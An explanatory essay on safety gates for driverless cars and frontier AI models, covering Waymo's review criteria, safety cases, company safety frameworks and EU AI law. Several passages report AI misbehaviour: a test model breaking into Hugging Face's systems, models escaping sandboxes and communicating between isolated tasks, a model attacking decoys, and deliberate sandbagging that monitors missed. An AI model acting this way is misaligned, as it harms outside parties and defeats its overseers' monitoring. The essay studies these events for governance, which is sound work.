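Attackers are a harder problem because they look for requests that the system handles wrongly. Even if their attempts were no cleverer than the test questions, someone who made 300 independent attempts on a system with a 1% failure rate would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers who learn from each refusal should do better. An AI model that can distinguish a test from real use may also behave better in the test, in which case a clean test record would be very weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

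Other evidence can partly make up for a shortage of tests. Engineers may know a lot about a braking system from its design and similar systems. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) mentions conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines such prior evidence with a record of safe operation while avoiding errors that would overstate safety. This can reduce the miles of driving a developer needs, but the developer then has to defend the prior evidence as well as the driving record.

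### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has to decide whether it has enough evidence to approve each major software release. It can't drive hundreds of millions of miles with each new version first, so it uses the twelve criteria set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
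|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the system's design, and the work done to control them |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks on the vehicle and its software |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its stated requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds to dangerous situations, compared with an attentive, unimpaired human |
| Predicted collision risk | How often the new release is likely to crash |
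| Impeded progress | Whether the car gets stuck or obstructs traffic |
| Rules of the road | Whether it obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves around people such as pedestrians and cyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How it performs in the kinds of conflict most likely to injure people, whether it starts them or responds to them |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each bug that staff find on the road or in simulation |
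| Risk management | Individual risks that remain above "very low" after mitigation, each of which needs review, approval and a deadline |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending all or part of the service |

Some of these criteria concern the car's performance, and others concern whether staff have properly completed a piece of work. Waymo sets or reconfirms a target for each one before a review begins. Senior staff then consider the results together, without combining them into a single score, and make what Favaro and colleagues call a "qualitative aggregation" of the remaining risk. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment. New criteria usually start out as background information and become part of the formal review once staff trust them.

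One good reason not to use a score is that an excellent average crash rate shouldn't cancel out a newly discovered bug that could kill a pedestrian. But a decision without fixed weights is hard for outsiders to check. Waymo publishes what it measures but not its targets, so readers can't tell what result would make it refuse a release. In one criterion, for example, the paper has an X in place of a percentage.

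Three tiers of people inside the company take part in the decision:

- Methodology owners each run one of the assessment methods. They propose targets and write a report on the new release.
- A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release.
- The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release, and is accountable for the whole process.

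Because the board approves the targets in advance, it can't quietly lower one after seeing a bad result. But the board both sets the targets and decides whether the company has met them. The paper names the board but not its members, so anyone outside Waymo still faces the problem of many hands.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The board can exclude dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, limit the total number of miles, or allow more of those miles in cities that Waymo knows well. A mileage limit reduces the damage if the prediction was wrong, though it doesn't make the car safer per mile. Kalra and Paddock had similarly recommended pilot studies because some uncertainty would remain whatever a developer did before release.

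### Waymo's crash record

Results from the road can later show whether such predictions were right. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Human benchmark, crashes per million miles | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
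|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

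Waymo chose these methods and has an interest in the result, but it has published the data, and others have studied the question. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, independently analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in this second group was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because federal rules don't require companies to disclose it. It considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

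The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore strong for the streets where they operate, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even driving that distance without a death would not quite show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo considers the mileage too low for a separate test of fatal crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

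These miles also cover many software versions. Waymo uses the comparison to check past predictions, and uses its twelve criteria and a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

### Safety cases and checklists

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It requires a team to show not just that it has done certain things, as with a checklist, but also why those things make the system safe.

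Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle around its campus at up to 15 miles an hour. The main claim of the safety case is that the shuttle is safe enough for this service. The argument for that claim rests on smaller ones: the shuttle detects people, stops in time, and lets staff halt it remotely. The evidence that it stops in time might be 300 braking tests without a failure.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also includes warrants and defeaters. A warrant is what a step in the argument depends on, such as the test track having the same surfaces as the campus. A defeater is something that could undo a claim. For example, wet leaves may cover the campus paths every autumn, and the test track may have no trees. The team could then run more tests, restrict the service to dry days, or record the doubt as a residual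 risk for someone to accept. With a checklist, the team could tick "300 braking tests passed" without addressing the leaves.

Checklists are still better for some purposes. A UN regulation on automated driving, which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses as an example, has both kinds of requirement. A car either keeps the specified following distance in a test or it doesn't, and a good argument shouldn't allow a car that fails to pass. The regulation also requires that the car not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. No finite list of tests can establish this, so the manufacturer has to argue that its tests cover enough of what could happen.

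Waymo's twelve criteria form the main branches of its safety case. For each one, Waymo argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the company's methods measure it credibly. Waymo uses the release review to check whether a particular version meets its targets, and the safety case to explain why meeting them would make the car safe enough.

The claim in a safety case should match the decision at the gate. In a trial scenario in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a company called RobotCorp has to present a safety case for an AI coding agent when it seeks funding for further work. RobotCorp claims only that it could later make the case that the agent is safe to deploy, once it has added certain controls and collected the evidence. This is a reasonable basis for funding the next stage but not for releasing the agent.

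### Arguing for the answer you want

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead. A team arguing that its system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away evidence against it. A long, well-organised argument may also persuade gatekeepers who would have noticed the gaps in a shorter one.

It helps when the people writing a safety case did not work on the project. Certified safety experts who had not developed or run Waymo's assessment methods led the writing of its safety case. The people responsible for the methods then checked the descriptions for accuracy, and another independent reviewer looked for bias. Favaro and colleagues give reducing confirmation bias as one reason for this arrangement. All these reviewers worked inside the company, though, so the arrangement protects against self-deception better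 than against commercial pressure.

Outside reviewers can test a safety case by trying to show that the AI system is unsafe to deploy, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They read the developer's published argument, listed possible defeaters and wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the safety case. They also recommend that reviewers list ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, so that it doesn't limit what they look for.

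The reviewers disputed the developer's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers even though nobody was trying to hide anything. They also found that the developer's tests moderately supported claims about the tested tasks but only weakly supported claims about real deployment. The rule of three fails because of the same gap between testing and deployment.

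The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and covered only one round of criticism. A company that wants to release a model within weeks would have to start such a review well before the final gate. The reviewers also had little contact with the developer and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case when deciding to deploy. Their criticism might improve the next case, but the developer had no obligation to answer it.

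Britain's nuclear regulations give the reviewer more power. The operator has to build the safety case, and specialist inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation assess it. Nobody may install or operate a reactor without a licence, and breaking its conditions can lead to an unlimited fine or prison. The operator's engineers presumably want to open their plant as much as any AI developer wants to release a model, but they have to convince a regulator that can keep it closed.

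## How do frontier AI developers gate training, internal use and release?

The companies that train the most capable AI models have mostly set their own gates, whereas a nuclear operator needs a licence from an independent regulator. They describe these gates in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

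Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or make a new decision. A threshold works as a gate only if crossing it stops a training run, launch or other activity until someone has assessed the safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy on stopping when a threshold is crossed. The same year, OpenAI added gates at earlier stages, after one of its models broke into another company's computers.

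### Where a gate can stand

A developer can put a gate before or during training, before its own staff use a model, before a limited release to selected users, or before general release. The gate before general release is the most familiar, but some dangers arise earlier. Thieves can copy a model as soon as it exists, staff may let it write and run the company's own code, and a model under test can attack other people's computers.

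A model's abilities grow over weeks or months of training, with few natural decision points, so a framework has to create them. OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A model trained with 64 times the effective compute of the last one would go through at least six rounds of tests on the way. Anthropic's first policy also set a three-month interval between rounds. Tests tied to compute keep up with a fast training run, and tests at fixed intervals can catch abilities that come from better tools and prompts after training has finished.

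OpenAI's current framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High can't go to users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Google DeepMind's third Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, extended its reviews from external launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

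Internal use still gets less coverage than release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

A limited release lets a developer learn from real use while few people can use the model to do harm. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have given some models to selected partners first. A limited release only works as a gate if the company decides beforehand what evidence it would need before widening access.

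### Three frameworks side by side

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.3, May 2026 | April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Third version, September 2025 |
| Capability thresholds | Include chemical and biological weapons, and AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
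| Required safeguards | Those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do; it recommends stronger ones for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security measures, and a safety case before release or some internal uses |
| Who decides | Anthropic's management | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
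| Who can object | An outside trust can request external review, and staff can report violations | The advisory group can recommend against release, and a board committee oversees decisions | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| What is published | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a safety roadmap | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Model cards and safety reports |

None of the three gives an outsider a veto over training or release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, comes closest to a separate forum. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. A critical review could embarrass the company, and the trust could raise it with the directors, but the model would stay on the market in the meantime.

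OpenAI publishes Capabilities Reports on what its models can do and Safeguards Reports on how it designed and tested the protections, as AiNews described when OpenAI introduced the Safeguards Reports. Together, they provide the evidence for each gate. In August 2026, there was a dispute over who prepares this evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each risk area all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts are compatible, and whether the team was disbanded matters less to the gate's independence than whether those leaders are also responsible for releasing products on time.

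Small changes in wording can move a threshold substantially. Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. Version 3.1 specifies the first meaning. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because researchers who are twice as productive would still have to wait for computing power, so capabilities might not advance twice as fast.

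### Anthropic drops its stopping rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance in helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place, and had to hold back training or release until it did. Each set of safeguards belonged to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models that capable.

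The commitments had some effect. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it built more accurate classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet the ASL-3 standard it put into effect in May 2025. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

Its record of compliance was good but imperfect. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year, it found four shortfalls:

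- One round of tests finished three days late.
- It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish a "6x scaling buffer", the margin that was supposed to reveal a danger before training reached it.

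Anthropic judged that each shortfall posed minimal risk, which seems right at least for the three-day delay. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. It acknowledged that the buffer was missing but did not add one, because nobody could make the necessary predictions with confidence. One of the two lessons it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change also narrowed an acceptance criterion shortly before the company had to meet it, although Anthropic did publish the change.

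By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. To avoid relying entirely on that determination, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

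Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite, two weeks later and gave three reasons for it. First, there was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but more powerful models exist by the time such a trial ends. Second, Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the US government had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

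Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself on rather than "hard commitments". In its Risk Reports, it explains how its models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and estimates the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside experts without major conflicts of interest must review these reports in full or nearly in full and publish their assessment. When the policy was announced, none of Anthropic's models required such a review, though the company was running pilots.

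Critics argue that a stopping rule matters only when stopping would require a large sacrifice, and that Anthropic removed its rule just as such a sacrifice became likely. On this view, the company's own success story counts against the rewrite. It built the ASL-3 classifiers because a binding requirement left it no other way to launch. A roadmap goal has less force, since Anthropic can miss one, give itself a poor grade and carry on. Goals can also be easy to meet. Thirty-seven days after publishing the first roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its goals, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

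Anthropic's best defence is that it could have kept the stopping rule in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and openly dropping a promise is better than making it meaningless. It also says that its commitment to scaling safely hasn't changed and, as Axios reported in August, that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Version 3.1 states more clearly that the company can pause whenever it sees fit, but every company has that freedom. Under the old policy, an outsider could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard and say that Anthropic had to stop.

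The later amendments partly make up for this. An updated internal policy gave employees more ways to report suspected violations, with protection from retaliation, and a way to ask about them informally. Version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over external review, and version 3.3, in May 2026, refined the rules for updating an individual model's risk assessment between regular reports. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic now has to explain more to its forums than it did in 2023, but it faces fewer consequences if the explanation is unconvincing.

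### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Competition was one reason Anthropic did not expect to meet the highest levels alone. OpenAI instead added an exception for it. Its April 2025 framework allows it to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective." Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a looser clause, which said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

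There is a sensible argument for such clauses, but when several companies follow it, decisions that each look defensible can together greatly increase the risk. If attackers can already get dangerous help from one unprotected model, a second company's refusals protect few people and inconvenience its honest customers. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack in a given year is 1% when all three leading developers have safeguards, 5% when one drops them, 6% when two do and 6.5% when all three do. The second company to drop its safeguards can say it adds only one percentage point, and the third only half a point. Once all three have done so, the risk is more than six times as high, but any one company would reduce it by only half a point by restoring its safeguards, so none has much reason to go first.

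OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, especially the requirement to announce an adjustment. But the company that wants the exception also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing how they work. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in *Path to Astra*. It seems to prefer a rule for everyone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

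### OpenAI puts gates on training

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The incident shows a weakness in matching scrutiny to risk. A developer decides how closely to watch a model by estimating its abilities, and if the estimate is too low, the precaution that would have revealed the mistake is missing.

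OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for about two weeks on models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early signs that another model, Astra, might be critically dangerous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

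New monitoring became compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for a training run.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own stopping rule. At the Critical level, the framework commits it to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard", as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this exit condition circular, because OpenAI has never published the standard that the safeguards would have to meet. Read literally, the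 condition would also let OpenAI end a halt by specifying safeguards without implementing them. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. This requirement is stricter, but again OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

OpenAI did more than write a specification. It put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the large run on August 28, and it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical. A strict reader might say that OpenAI should have stopped all development on August 7, when it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. Instead, it continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The framework has no rule for a model that is only probably Critical, so outsiders can't determine whether this broke the promise.

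On September 28 OpenAI published guidelines that would put a proper gate at this point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because new abilities emerge in ways that make the argument harder than it is for aircraft or reactors. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn described the procedure in detail, in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

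- The training team documents how it has trained the model to behave, contained it and set up monitoring.
- Someone else writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders review the case, among them a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
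- The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Several of the eight duties appear here, including named ownership, independent challenge and authority to stop. The individual vetoes help with the problem of many hands, because no reviewer can later claim to have been outvoted. The automatic pause may be the best idea, because it stops the run if nobody responds. Normally a run continues unless somebody intervenes, so an overnight alert has no effect until a person reads it.

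The procedure also has limits. The reviewers all work for OpenAI, and some of them lead the research they are judging. Auditors and the board's safety committee should be able to check the documents, but no outsider has a veto. The guidelines are recommendations that OpenAI was still putting into practice and expected to revise. Under them, OpenAI should notify affected outsiders quickly after a serious incident and publish its findings once an investigation ends.

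According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI had already announced another pause in training its latest models by the day the guidelines appeared in China. The pause followed a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using its strongest models to attack the sandboxes where it trains and tests models. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Without this testing, a document stating that a run was contained would have missed all three weaknesses.

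By November OpenAI had arranged its safeguards by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for containing models during research, testing their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and watching them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training now takes place offline, that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August target of 30 minutes for an alert still applies, a model that misbehaves in a less obvious way than reaching the internet could continue for half an hour before anyone gives that order.

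### GPT-6 Astra at each gate

Astra was the first model to go through most of these gates with a Critical rating. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened operating system, where it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

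OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and one browser and one operating system hardly count as many. The company cautiously gave the model the higher rating anyway.

OpenAI ran the benchmarks with the wider access it planned to give defenders, not the default customer settings. The scores are therefore good evidence of inherent risk, but they don't show whether the company was right to accept the residual risk.

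| Gate | Conditions for Astra |
|---|---|
| Training | Stricter isolation and monitoring; the largest run waited until August 28 |
| Internal use | Encrypted copies of the model, an alignment test it had to pass, then a period of restricted use before staff could use it more widely for coding |
| Limited release | A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, with defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue |
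| General release | Trained refusals, software to detect misuse, stricter refusals for risky accounts, and monitors that can pause or stop the model's work |

The gate on internal use is the newest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the alignment tests "blocking", meaning that staff can't use the model until it passes them. OpenAI also monitored all internal use in which the model could operate tools, and the monitors alerted people who could stop the work. It then adapted this monitoring system for customers, so the internal gate produced some of the safeguards for release as well as some of the evidence for the release gate.

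OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's API stops.

The evidence on Astra's own conduct was encouraging but weaker than it looked, and OpenAI added important caveats only after the release, when they were less useful. OpenAI had recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to the model's training and the incident. It also warned that an absence of observed failures didn't establish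 reliability in other settings, and told readers to weigh the results together with signs that the model can recognise a test.

When OpenAI had Astra underperform on purpose in testing, which researchers call sandbagging, the company's monitors did not detect it. A model that hid its abilities could therefore score below a capability threshold and never trigger the gate. This can't have lowered Astra's cyber rating, which was already at the top of the scale. But for a future model close to a threshold, a low score would no longer be good evidence of low ability.

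### Perplexity as a common limit

Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous, and OpenAI found that pausing on its own put it at a disadvantage. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed an answer to both problems. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as safety methods and human abilities improved. If all the leading companies followed the same rules, a company that stopped at a limit would no longer fall behind the others.

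To tell when a model reaches a limit, the company suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* tokens, and the model gave the *i*th one a probability *p*ᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity is appealing because it falls fairly smoothly as models improve, and a company can compute it easily during training. A laboratory trial of biological risk, by contrast, can take so long that the model is out of date before the trial ends. OpenAI had already published its own scores over time to help establish a common measure.

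But perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is an incomplete guide to what the model can do. It mainly reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning can make the same model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into a network, with little or no improvement in its perplexity. If perplexity were limited, a company could stop pretraining just before the threshold and get further gains from reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI had spent the autumn building gates. A company could also stay within the limit by leaving out training text that resembled the test, which would make its score worse.

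Even honest companies would struggle to compare their models' perplexities. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −300. One model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a perplexity of exp(300/250), or about 3.3, and the second exp(300/200), or about 4.5. Measuring per character removes this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI's published record used its own code, which other companies can't see. A limit defined by human ability is also awkward, because language models have for years predicted the next word better than people do.

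Perplexity might still be useful as a trigger for further testing. A sudden drop during pretraining could require a company to stop and run slower, more expensive tests before continuing. Perplexity would be a poor choice as the only limit, but OpenAI didn't propose using it that way.

The other half of the proposal, what a company must show to pass, is less developed. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the limit should be or what would count as passing. GPT-6 Astra would have been a difficult first case because its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI disclosed that weakness when it released the model.

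## Which gates does the law impose?

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits depends on rival companies agreeing to them. A legislature could impose a gate on every company, but most AI laws let the company that built a system decide whether to release it. These laws mainly change how much the company has to disclose and what consequences it can face after release.

| Who decides | Main examples | What others can do |
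|---|---|---|
| The developer, under a policy it has to document | Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois; EU rules for the most capable models | Fine the developer; in the EU, also restrict or recall the model |
| The developer, by certifying itself | Most high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Inspect the file later and order a withdrawal |
| An independent assessor | Most medical software and some biometric systems in the EU | Refuse a certificate before sale |
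| The state | Driverless cars in California; two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Refuse or withdraw permission |

The law bans some uses of AI, so they have no gate, and no manager can accept their residual risk. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the EU AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent since December 2, 2026.

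### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. For example, a firm that wants to sell software that ranks job applicants would be selling a high-risk system.

The firm must first identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must test the software against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and reduce the risks "as far as technically feasible", which is slightly softer than the 2021 draft's "as far as possible". Someone must then judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act doesn't specify who, or how much risk is too much, so in practice the firm decides, as the bank does when it uses NIST's framework.

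The next step is the conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring software, the firm does this itself. It reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The declaration must include the signatory's name and position. None of the four voluntary texts requires a named signatory, although the signatory here vouches for compliance with the Act, which isn't quite the same as accepting a stated risk.

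Other systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. If a vendor sold the sepsis alert from the earlier example in Europe, a notified body would probably have to examine it under the rules for medical devices. Some biometric systems also need a notified body if the developer hasn't fully applied official standards. This is a real gate because the notified body can refuse a certificate, and the product can't lawfully go on sale without it. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor.

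After the sale, the firm has to monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. National authorities can order the firm to fix, withdraw or recall the software, and can fine the firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority and may be entitled to an explanation from the employer of the software's role. This redress is stronger than any the voluntary texts offer, but it doesn't include a new hiring decision.

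None of the firm's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and August 2, 2028, for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of developers and the organisations that use their systems.

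The EU wanted the necessary standards and support measures to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. That is reasonable, because a firm can't reliably certify itself against unfinished standards. But the delay gives sellers of hiring software another 16 months without this gate, during which job seekers lack its protection.

### The acceptance decision in the Code of Practice

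The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. ComplexDiscovery noted that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, was due to take on its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026. Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta declined.

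The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. It requires an explicit decision on whether to accept their risks:

1. The developer defines tiers of risk, based partly on what a model can do, and explains how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable.
2. It tests the model, applies safeguards, and compares the results with those criteria, leaving a safety margin for error.
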